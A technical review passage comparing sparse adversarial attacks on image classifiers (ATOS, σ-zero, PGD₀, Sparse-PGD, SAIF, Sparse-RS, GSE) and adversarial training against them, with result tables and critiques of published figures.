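The factor of σ² in step 2 has the same purpose as SL0's shrinking step, and a similar limit applies. For single elements, the step size times λₛ should be at most 1. In the element-wise runs on CIFAR-10 this product was 1.2, slightly over the limit. When windows overlap, the curvatures of the groups add up, which lowers the limit. An element belongs to up to 16 windows in the CIFAR-10 setting (4 × 4 windows, moved one pixel at a time) and up to 64 in the ImageNet setting (16 × 16, moved two at a time). This helps explain why λₛ was only 0.02 to 0.05 in those runs.

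With the extra σ², the count pushes an element back towards zero with strength λₛ · |δᵢ| · exp(−δᵢ²/2σ²). This push is strongest at |δᵢ| = σ, where it equals 0.61λₛσ, and an element grows past σ only if the loss pushes it outwards harder than that. At σ = 1 the loss pushes almost no element that hard, so the perturbation is dense and faint, with changes roughly proportional to the gradient. Each time σ halves, the maximum push towards zero halves too, and the elements with the strongest gradients pass σ first. As they raise the wrong class's probability, the loss pushes less on the others, which stay below σ.

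After ten stages in the element-wise attack, σ is 1/512. Rounding removes any change smaller than 1/510, which is half a colour step, so it sets the elements still below σ to exactly zero. Without this rounding, ATOS would leave small values in place of zeros, as SL0 does.

Once an element is several times larger than σ, the smoothed count no longer pushes it toward zero, so only the loss can undo an early change that turns out to be unnecessary. σ-zero uses a rising threshold to remove such changes and saves the sparsest successful perturbation it finds, whereas ATOS returns the perturbation from the end of the run. ATOS also raises λ after a failure but does not try a lower λ after a success, so it may make more changes than necessary to an image that is easy to attack.

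### What the convergence theorem assumes

Heshmati and colleagues prove that, at a fixed σ, ATOS's steps converge to a critical point of the objective. They assume that the steps have at least one limit point, which clipping to the box ensures, and that the objective has the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, a technical condition that excludes some badly behaved functions. The proof also requires each step to lower the objective by enough, and for this they rely on their step-size limits and the earlier paper on gradual sparsification (GSA).

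A critical point is not necessarily the sparsest perturbation. It also might not cause an error, so the algorithm checks the prediction at the end.

The step-size requirement is also harder to meet than it appears in the proof, because it applies to the whole objective. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the loss can jump, so no step size is small enough everywhere. The term for the largest change is convex, but with p = 10,000 and λ∞ = 0.2 its curvature can reach about 1,000. A safe step size would then be about 0.001, but the experiments used 0.2.

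### Results for elements and pixels

The tests used three undefended networks. One was a small CIFAR-10 network with 79.5% accuracy, attacked on every test image it classified correctly. The other two, ResNet-152 and the transformer ViT-S/16, were each attacked on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. The next table adds ATOS to the earlier comparison of PGD₀ and GSA. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

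| Network and goal | PGD₀, pixels | GSA, pixels | Pixel-wise ATOS, pixels | GSA, elements | Element-wise ATOS, elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network, any wrong class | 7 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 14 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network, hardest target | 22 | 38 | 16 | 51 | 35 |
| ResNet-152, any wrong class | 393 | 503 | 98 | 548 | 141 |
| ResNet-152, hardest target | 2,496 | 1,338 | 396 | 1,532 | 691 |
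| ViT-S/16, any wrong class | 170 | 142 | 211 | 165 | 371 |
| ViT-S/16, hardest target | 2,966 | 520 | 501 | 631 | 899 |

On ResNet-152, ATOS changed far fewer pixels than GSA or PGD₀. It took about 5.5 seconds per image, compared with 17.6 for GSA and 3.2 to 5.6 for PGD₀.

On ViT-S/16, however, pixel-wise ATOS changed more pixels than both competitors when any wrong class was allowed, and GSA changed fewer elements than element-wise ATOS for both goals. The pixel result contradicts the paper's summary, which describes pixel-wise ATOS as consistently changing the fewest pixels except on ResNet-152. In the table, pixel-wise ATOS changed the fewest pixels on ResNet-152 too, by a wide margin.

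When the changes also had to be faint, pixel-wise ATOS changed the fewest pixels in five of six comparisons. The exception was the hardest target on ResNet-152, where ATOS changed 1,896 pixels and GSA 1,709. On the small network, with any wrong class allowed, ATOS changed 48 pixels and GSA 76, and the largest change averaged about 0.03 for both. But GSA kept to a limit of about 0.03 on every image, while ATOS could go up to 0.06, so ATOS could change fewer pixels on difficult images by making stronger changes. The paper promotes ATOS as needing no preset limit on the size of changes, but these runs included one, which the paper says was for fairness.

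Some of ATOS's lead may come from tuning. Heshmati and colleagues chose its step size and weights by grid search for individual experiments. For example, λₛ ranged from 0.2 on ViT-S/16 to 1 on the small network. They also searched for good settings for the other attacks, so this does not make the comparison unfair, but anyone testing a new network would have to repeat the search. σ-zero used one set of settings for most of its results.

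The comparison also leaves out σ-zero, the closest rival. In its own tests, σ-zero needed a median of 5 elements on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18, and GreedyFool needed a median of 27 pixels on ImageNet. The networks and images differ, so these figures do not show that ATOS is worse. But they are low enough that ATOS may not be the sparsest attack available, even though it beats PGD₀ and GSA.

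### Other attacks on groups of pixels

StrAttack (Xu, Liu and colleagues, *Structured Adversarial Attack*, 2018) penalises the sum of the groups' L2 norms. This penalty is the group version of the L1 norm, and its proximal mapping is a soft threshold, which shrinks a group's norm from r to r − t, or to zero if r is below the threshold t. StrAttack combines the penalty with the loss and the box constraint by giving each part of the problem its own copy of the perturbation and gradually forcing the copies to be equal.

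Overlapping windows made StrAttack's perturbations less sparse. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the average number of changed elements rose from 487 to 562. In StrAttack, every group that contains an element helps to shrink it, however large the group's other changes are. In ATOS, a group no longer shrinks its elements once it contains a large change.

*Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) introduced FWnucl, which treats the perturbation as a matrix and limits its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Each iteration mixes in a pattern whose rows are all multiples of one row, and the result looks like blur. A group version confines each new pattern to one block. Limiting the nuclear norm does not limit the number of changed pixels, so FWnucl's high pixel counts in these comparisons are unsurprising. *Trace-Norm Adversarial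 Examples* (2020) reports that such perturbations change nearly every pixel by 1 to 5 colour steps.

*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2023) needs no predefined groups and divides the attack into two phases. The first penalises the sum of √|δᵢ|, which lies between the L1 norm and the count of nonzero elements. For a weight λ, the proximal mapping of this penalty sets elements below 1.5λ^(2/3) to zero and reduces those just above by a third. After each step, GSE blurs a map of the changed pixels and lowers the weight wherever the blurred map is not zero, so new changes tend to appear beside old ones. The second phase adjusts only the values within the region found by the first, using an L2 penalty to keep them small. It therefore cannot correct a poor choice of region.

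In the GSE paper's own tests, where any wrong class counted as a success, GSE changed an average of 42 pixels on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 118 for StrAttack and 460 for FWnucl. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the averages were 1,629, 7,265 and 13,760 respectively.

### Fewer pixels or fewer blocks

Heshmati and colleagues compared group-wise ATOS with GSE and FWnucl on the same three networks. They moved an 8 × 8 window across each image one pixel at a time and counted every position that contained a changed pixel as a touched block. FWnucl succeeded on only 14% to 86% of images, so the table leaves it out. GSE succeeded on at least 98.4% of images and ATOS on all of them. Each cell gives the number of changed pixels, then the number of touched blocks.

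| Network and goal | GSE | Group-wise ATOS |
|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network, any wrong class | 29, 150 | 15, 146 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network, hardest target | 75, 267 | 52, 259 |
| ResNet-152, any wrong class | 558, 1,392 | 666, 998 |
| ResNet-152, hardest target | 2,953, 5,830 | 1,957, 2,261 |
| ViT-S/16, any wrong class | 374, 1,107 | 860, 860 |
| ViT-S/16, hardest target | 2,325, 5,113 | 2,644, 2,644 |

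ATOS affected fewer blocks than GSE in all six rows, though GSE changed fewer pixels in three of them. On ResNet-152, with any wrong class allowed, ATOS changed 108 more pixels than GSE but confined them to a smaller area. This is expected because ATOS directly penalises the number of windows. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the two attacks affected almost the same number of blocks.

The ATOS figures for ViT-S/16 are probably wrong, because the average number of pixels and the average number of blocks are identical in both rows. A square patch of 860 pixels that lies away from the image edge touches about 1,300 blocks of this kind, and scattered pixels touch more. If 860 is the correct number of pixels, ATOS probably touched more blocks than GSE in that row, not fewer. If 860 is the correct number of blocks, the pixel count should be lower.

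ATOS had a much larger lead over StrAttack when both attacks had to keep their changes faint. On the two ImageNet networks, StrAttack changed 4.6 to 6.9 times as many pixels as ATOS did, and its largest changes were also bigger. Of these tests, this one comes closest to comparing a count with an L1-type penalty for groups, but the comparison isn't clean because the two attacks also use different solvers.

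The homotopy attack's results can depend heavily on the implementation. Its group version, which counts groups from a fixed partition of the image, often failed in the ATOS comparison. But Sadiku and colleagues ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 images and reported 100% success, with 55 changed pixels compared with 43 for GSE.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for a model to give a different answer. For an image classifier, it could be a photo of a cougar altered slightly to give the animal a cheetah's markings. A targeted attack solves much the same problem, but on an ordinary network its output is usually meaningless to people. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found that a non-robust network could become highly confident in the new class even when no visible feature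 of that class appeared. On networks trained to resist attacks, high confidence required meaningful changes. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) calls such robustness necessary for counterfactual explanations, and *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) also regards plain attacks as impractical for non-robust models.

Heshmati and colleagues therefore applied group-wise ATOS, with the term for the largest change, to two robust ImageNet networks. In their examples, ATOS replaced parts of the original object with features of the new class. The new class was similar to the original when any wrong class was allowed. When the target was "snail", ATOS produced different images for the two networks, which they take as a sign that the networks recognise snails differently. They judged FWnucl's changes to be noise-like and StrAttack's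 not always meaningful. GSE sometimes failed to change the prediction.

The evidence for this use is thin. It consists of two ImageNet photographs, and the authors themselves judged which changes look meaningful.

The ATOS paper also reports an interpretability score, introduced by Xu and colleagues, which measures how much of a perturbation's L2 norm falls on the elements that a saliency map marks as most important to the prediction. ATOS scored higher than StrAttack and about the same as the homotopy attack. However, those tests used undefended networks, and the paper describes the perturbations for these networks as not meaningful to the human eye. The saliency map also comes from the network's gradients, so any attack that follows the gradients closely should score well. A high score shows that the changes are where the network is sensitive, but it doesn't show that a person could learn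 anything from them.

Boreiko and colleagues tested their explanations more thoroughly, by asking 18 machine-learning researchers to rate changes to 94 images. The changes were made under limits on the L1, L1.5 or L2 norm. The L1.5 norm is defined like the other two but with a power of 1.5, and is a compromise between them.

| Share of ratings | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
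| Introduces meaningful features of the new class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The sparsest changes did worst on all three questions. The L1 limit often gave single pixels unnatural, extreme colours, while the L2 limit spread changes into the background. An element-wise L0 attack would probably have the same problem as L1, but worse. Group-wise ATOS could avoid it because it keeps changes together and limits their size, but it has not yet been tested this way.

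## Attacks that do not smooth the count, and how results compare

σ-zero and ATOS minimise an approximate count, and find out along the way how many changes they need. Several rival attacks instead fix a budget of k pixels in advance and look for the most damaging change within it. This gives the tester exact control over the number of pixels and removes the need to balance sparsity against the loss. But the attack still has to choose which k pixels to change, and if it settles on poor ones early, it may never find better ones.

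### PGD₀: keeping the best pixels after each step

Croce and Hein built PGD₀, also written PGD-L0, from projected gradient descent, the standard attack for dense noise. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Take a gradient step that raises the network's loss, usually a long one.
2. Clip every colour value to the valid range.
3. Compute each pixel's gain, which is the sum of v² − (v − c)² over its colours. Here v is the colour's total change before clipping and c is the change after it.
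4. Keep the k pixels with the largest gains and restore the others to their original values.

The homotopy attack uses the same quantity to decide which elements to keep. In the earlier three-element example, PGD₀ with k = 1 therefore moves one of the last two elements by its full range. This is the best possible solution, which both L1 minimisation and σ-zero fail to find.

The same rule makes it hard to replace a pixel later. Suppose a grey pixel has already changed by its full range of 1 and the next step pushes it 0.5 further. Then v is 1.5 and c is 1, so the gain is 2. An unchanged pixel that can also change by up to 1 needs a step of more than 1.5 to exceed that gain, so its gradient must be more than three times as large. This helps explain why Zhong and Liu (2024) describe PGD₀ in *Sparse-PGD* as very likely to get trapped in a local maximum.

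Croce and Hein's paper also introduced CornerSearch, which needs no gradients. It tries eight extreme colours at every pixel, ranks these single changes by their effect on the logits, and tests random combinations of the best ones. On a CIFAR-10 network, it changed a median of 2 pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool. On larger images, it took about 55 times as long as SparseFool.

### Sparse-PGD: separate positions and values

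Zhong and Liu's attack writes the perturbation as a product, δ = p × m. The array p holds a possible change for every colour value, and the mask m has a 1 for each pixel that the attack changes and a 0 for the rest. Since the search can't make small changes to a mask of zeros and ones, each pixel also has a continuous score. One iteration has these steps:

1. Move the values in p by 0.25 in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them to the valid range.
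2. Move the scores along their own gradient.
3. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores.
4. If the network still predicts correctly and the mask has not changed for three iterations, replace all the scores with random ones.

A pixel's score rises roughly in proportion to its gradient times its current value in p. Once that value reaches the edge of the valid range, this product equals the pixel's weight times the most the pixel can change. For a linear score, ranking pixels by this product gives the fewest changes.

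The attack has two versions. One updates p only at the k selected pixels, which refines the current choice. The other updates p everywhere, so an unselected pixel already has a useful value if the mask later selects it.

Zhong and Liu tested the attack's components on an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 20 pixels. PGD₀ without restarts left 49.4% of images correctly classified. Separating positions from values weakened the attack, leaving 58.0% correctly classified. Adding continuous scores lowered the figure to 33.9%, and random restarts of the scores lowered it to 18.1%. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from its ability to abandon a set of pixels. σ-zero can also replace pixels, but it has no comparable way to switch to a completely different set.

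### SAIF: an L1 limit on the mask

SAPF, a 2020 attack based on "perturbation factorization", had already split the perturbation into values and positions. It solves for the two parts with the method of multiple copies that StrAttack uses. In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) report that SAPF took 1,142 seconds per ImageNet image and failed at every budget they tried. They were testing a competitor to their own attack, so SAPF's developers might have got better results.

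SAIF relaxes the mask so that each entry can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The entries must sum to at most k, which is an L1 limit. At each iteration, SAIF finds the k elements that would help most according to the gradient. It then moves the mask part of the way towards selecting exactly those elements, and the values part of the way towards their largest allowed changes. Every new point is an average of permitted points, so no projection is needed. SAIF took 15 seconds per ImageNet image.

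Averaging masks can produce one that changes more than k elements. With k = 1, for example, the average of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which still sums to 1 but changes two elements. The published algorithm has no final step that cuts the mask back to k elements.

This may explain some surprising results. Imtiaz and colleagues report that SAIF fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 91.2% of images by changing one colour value. CornerSearch tries extreme colours at every pixel, yet changing one whole pixel fooled its network on at most about half of the images. In Zhong and Liu's tests on an undefended network, SAIF left 31.8% of images correctly classified even when it could change ten pixels. The networks differ, but the gap is so large that the 91.2% figure is hard to accept.

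### Sparse-RS: random search

Sparse-RS maintains a set of k pixels and their colours. At each iteration it swaps some of them for randomly chosen pixels with new colours, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. It swaps many pixels at first and fewer later, so it searches widely before refining its choice.

This search works even under gradient masking, where a network's gradients are misleading and can point away from the changes that would fool it. Attacks that follow gradients, including σ-zero, ATOS, PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD, will then overstate the network's robustness.

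Sparse-RS makes slow progress. Zhong and Liu found that it became much weaker with fewer than about 100 iterations, and that Sparse-PGD clearly outperformed it on most networks below 1,000 iterations. With 10,000 iterations, the two took similar times on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images (59 minutes for Sparse-RS and 42 to 45 for Sparse-PGD). PGD₀, with many restarts and targets, took 750 minutes.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches. Its attack, GRS, uses gradients to propose changes and the loss to determine whether to keep them. A misleading gradient can therefore waste a step, but the search does not have to follow it.

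### A 2025 attack that is closer to smoothing

*Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a faint dense perturbation and learns a weight for each element. It drops elements whose weight falls below a threshold. The objective adds a penalty for the number that remain, counted with a step function that is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it.

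The step function has no useful derivative, so the attack replaces its derivative with a narrow Gaussian:

exp(−(u/a)²) / (a√π)

Here u is the distance above the threshold, and the width a is 0.1. This Gaussian is the exact derivative of a smooth step, so the attack computes an exact count but follows the gradient of a smoothed one. Unlike SL0, it keeps the width fixed.

It handles the box constraint in an unusual way, letting each remaining element move in either direction by at most the distance to the nearer end of its range. A value of 0.1 can rise by only 0.1, although there is room for 0.9, and a completely black or white value can't change at all. This guarantees a valid image without clipping, but it rules out the large changes that sparse attacks usually rely on.

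Lin and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on every image, with an average of 44 changes on CIFAR-10 and 57 on ImageNet when any wrong class counted as success. Perturbations computed on ResNet-101 also fooled ResNet-152 on 89.9% of images, compared with 67.8% for the next best attack. On VGG-16, their attack took 4.6 seconds per image and Sparse-RS took 69.

They also use the perturbations to explain errors. In one example, some changes cover a candle's wick and others add a shape like toilet tissue, the class the network then predicts. They call the first kind "obscuring noise" and the second "leading noise". The distinction is intuitive, but it rests on a few example images and heat maps.

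### Why published figures disagree

Without a test of both attacks on the same images, we can't tell whether σ-zero or Lin and colleagues' newer attack needs fewer changes. σ-zero needed a median of 5 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and Lin and colleagues reported 44 for their attack. But the results for FMN, which both papers tested, also differed widely, with a median of 7 changes in σ-zero's tests and an average of 106 in Lin and colleagues'. Relative to FMN, σ-zero reduced the changes by 29% and the newer attack by 58%. This doesn't show that the newer attack is better, because FMN may have run with poor settings.

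Even the same two attacks, SparseFool and PGD₀, can rank differently in different papers. Croce and Hein allowed 100 pixels on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and SparseFool succeeded on 49.4% of images and PGD₀ on 39.3%. In the GreedyFool paper's ImageNet test, PGD₀ did much better than SparseFool. Imtiaz and colleagues allowed 100 elements, and on one network PGD₀ succeeded on 5.7% of images and SparseFool on 32.1%. They also list PGD₀ as a black-box attack, although it needs gradients, so it is not clear what they ran.

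Fixed-budget attacks do badly when they are measured by the number of changes they need. Lin and colleagues report an average of 167 changes for Sparse-RS on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. In Zhong and Liu's tests on an undefended ResNet-18, Sparse-RS fooled the network on every image with 15 pixels, or at most 45 elements. Zhong and Liu had tuned the attack, whereas Lin and colleagues generally used each paper's own settings. Fixed-budget attacks also don't minimise the number of pixels they change within the budget, so their average depends on how the tester chose the budget.

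Fixed-budget tests can put minimum-norm attacks at a disadvantage. Zhong and Liu cut SparseFool's perturbations down to 20 pixels after the search, which often undoes the misclassification. A 21-pixel perturbation that fools the network may then count as a complete failure.

Comparisons also depend on the unit counted and the attack's goal. Lin and colleagues give a count of 44 "pixels", or 1.45%, for CIFAR-10, but they appear to be counting elements, since 44 is 1.4% of an image's 3,072 elements and 4.3% of its pixels. Targeting the least likely class raised their ImageNet average from 57 to 136.

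### A comparison on the same networks

Zhong and Liu provide the best basis for a direct comparison because they ran every attack on the same CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 20 pixels, for 10,000 iterations or until the results stopped improving. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. They trained the last network, sTRADES, against Sparse-PGD. A dash marks a missing result.

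| Attack | Undefended | L-infinity training | L2 training | L1 training | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 80.7 | 89.8 |
| SparseFool, cut to 20 pixels | 17.5 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 65.4 | 88.3 |
| SAIF | 3.2 | 42.7 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 84.9 |
| PGD₀ | 0.4 | 21.4 | 17.2 | 39.8 | 86.1 |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 0.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 17.9 | 81.7 |
| Sparse-RS, tuned | 0.0 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 25.0 | 61.8 |
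| Sparse-AutoAttack | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 16.9 | 61.7 |
| GRS | – | – | – | – | 58.0† |
| σ-zero, default settings | – | – | – | – | 85.8† |
| ATOS | – | – | – | – | – |
| Lin and colleagues' attack | – | – | – | – | – |

The figures marked † come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. They appear to be for the same network, since Sparse-AutoAttack left 61.3% in that paper.

Sparse-PGD was the strongest gradient-based attack on every network, but Sparse-RS beat it on the L-infinity-trained network and, by 20 points, on sTRADES. The comparison is weak evidence about smoothed counts, because σ-zero's only entry comes from the pixel-based test described earlier, which put it at a disadvantage. Nobody has reported results for ATOS or for Lin and colleagues' attack in these tests, which also include no L1 attack designed for a fixed pixel budget.

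### Why one failed attack proves little

Networks trained against PGD₀ are the clearest example of how testing with a single attack can overstate robustness. With a budget of 20 pixels, one such network still classified 56.0% of images correctly under PGD₀, but only 9.9% under Sparse-PGD and 2.9% under Sparse-RS. The network had learned to resist PGD₀'s search method, although almost every image could still be changed within the budget to fool it.

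Sparse-AutoAttack guards against this by running three attacks in turn, each for up to 10,000 iterations:

1. Sparse-PGD with updates to all values.
2. Sparse-PGD with updates only at the selected pixels.
3. Sparse-RS.

Each attack runs only on the images on which the previous ones failed, so the combined attack is at least as strong as the best of the three. The combined attack took 148 minutes for 1,000 images on the sTRADES network, about three and a half times as long as one run of Sparse-PGD.

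Sparse-AutoAttack works because its component attacks fail on different networks. Sparse-RS provided nearly all of its strength on sTRADES, and Sparse-PGD provided most of it on the L1- and L2-trained networks. Sparse-AutoAttack does not include σ-zero, which would add a third kind of search.

Even this result is only an upper limit on robustness. GRS reduced accuracy on the sTRADES network by about another three points. Proving that no change of k pixels can fool a network requires a verifier such as Deng and colleagues', and such verifiers work only for much smaller budgets.

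### Training against sparse attacks

Adversarial training runs an attack on each batch of training images and updates the network's weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly. Zhong and Liu used 20 steps of Sparse-PGD per batch in two versions of adversarial training. The simpler version, sAT, trains on the altered images alone. The other, sTRADES, balances accuracy on clean images against keeping the predictions for clean and altered images similar.

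They adapted the attack to the short run by choosing one of its two update rules at random for each batch and waiting ten iterations instead of three before abandoning a set of pixels. They also trained with a larger budget than they used for testing, 120 pixels instead of 20 on CIFAR-10.

Under Sparse-AutoAttack, the network trained with sAT classified 36.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the one trained with sTRADES classified 61.7% correctly. The best network trained against a different kind of perturbation reached 16.9%, and the networks trained against PGD₀ reached 2.4% and 4.5%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with a budget of 200 pixels, sAT training reached 61.2% and PGD₀ training reached 1.8%.

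Some of this protection carried over to changes in blocks. When Zhong and Liu let the attack alter one 5 × 5 patch, accuracy was 1.7% for the undefended network and 26.7% for sTRADES. Training on such patches raised accuracy to 55.9%.

Cutting the training attack from 20 steps to one saves most of the computing time but makes the trained network much less robust. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. The one-step attack chooses poor positions, and the rough loss surface described earlier makes training unstable. Their method, Fast-LS-L0, keeps the single step and smooths the loss over the network's weights instead.

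It does so partly by mixing the loss on clean images with the loss on altered ones. Let d be the distance between the worst perturbations before and after a tiny change in the weights. Their bound on the resulting jump in the gradient is

Ld + 4M

where L measures how strongly the input affects the gradient and M how fast the logits change with the weights. If the altered images have a weight of α in the loss and the clean ones have 1 − α, the bound becomes

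αLd + 2(1 + α)M

With α = 0.5, a sudden switch to distant pixels therefore has half the effect. The method also replaces the usual labels, which give the correct class a probability of 100%, with softer ones based on the network's earlier predictions. The softer labels limit how fast the loss itself can change.

The soft labels helped most. One-step sTRADES had an accuracy of 31.0%. Adding random noise to the training images raised it to 46.9%, adding the soft labels instead raised it to 61.4%, and adding both raised it to 63.0%. The next table compares the version with both to 20-step training on CIFAR-10, using the same graphics card. The last three columns give accuracy under attack with 20 pixels.

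| Training method | Time | Clean accuracy | Best Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, 20 steps | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with noise and soft labels, 20 steps | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-L0, 1 step | 50 min | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

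Fast-LS-L0 was slightly more accurate than plain sTRADES under attack and took less than a sixth of the time, but it was 7.3 points less accurate on clean images. With the same additions, using 20 steps was still 2.5 points better than using one.

The gap between Sparse-PGD and Sparse-AutoAttack also shrank, from 20 points on plain sTRADES to about 4 on Fast-LS-L0. Gradients seem to be more useful for finding weaknesses in the smoother network. σ-zero's poor default results on sparse-trained networks may therefore partly reflect how those networks were trained, and the same could apply to any attack based on a smoothed count.

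An attack used in training has to find useful positions within a few steps. Sparse-RS is the stronger test of a trained sTRADES network, yet Zhong and Liu report that training with 20 steps of it gave almost no robustness. Sparse-PGD training normally stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. Without this rule, even 20-step sAT failed in the same way as one-step training.

σ-zero is a poor fit for this role in its published form. It usually runs for 1,000 iterations, which would turn five hours of training into roughly ten days if the time grew in proportion. It also spends many of those iterations removing changes after it has fooled the network, whereas training can use any strong perturbation within the budget. A short, fixed-budget version might work better, but neither training paper reports an experiment with a smoothed count.
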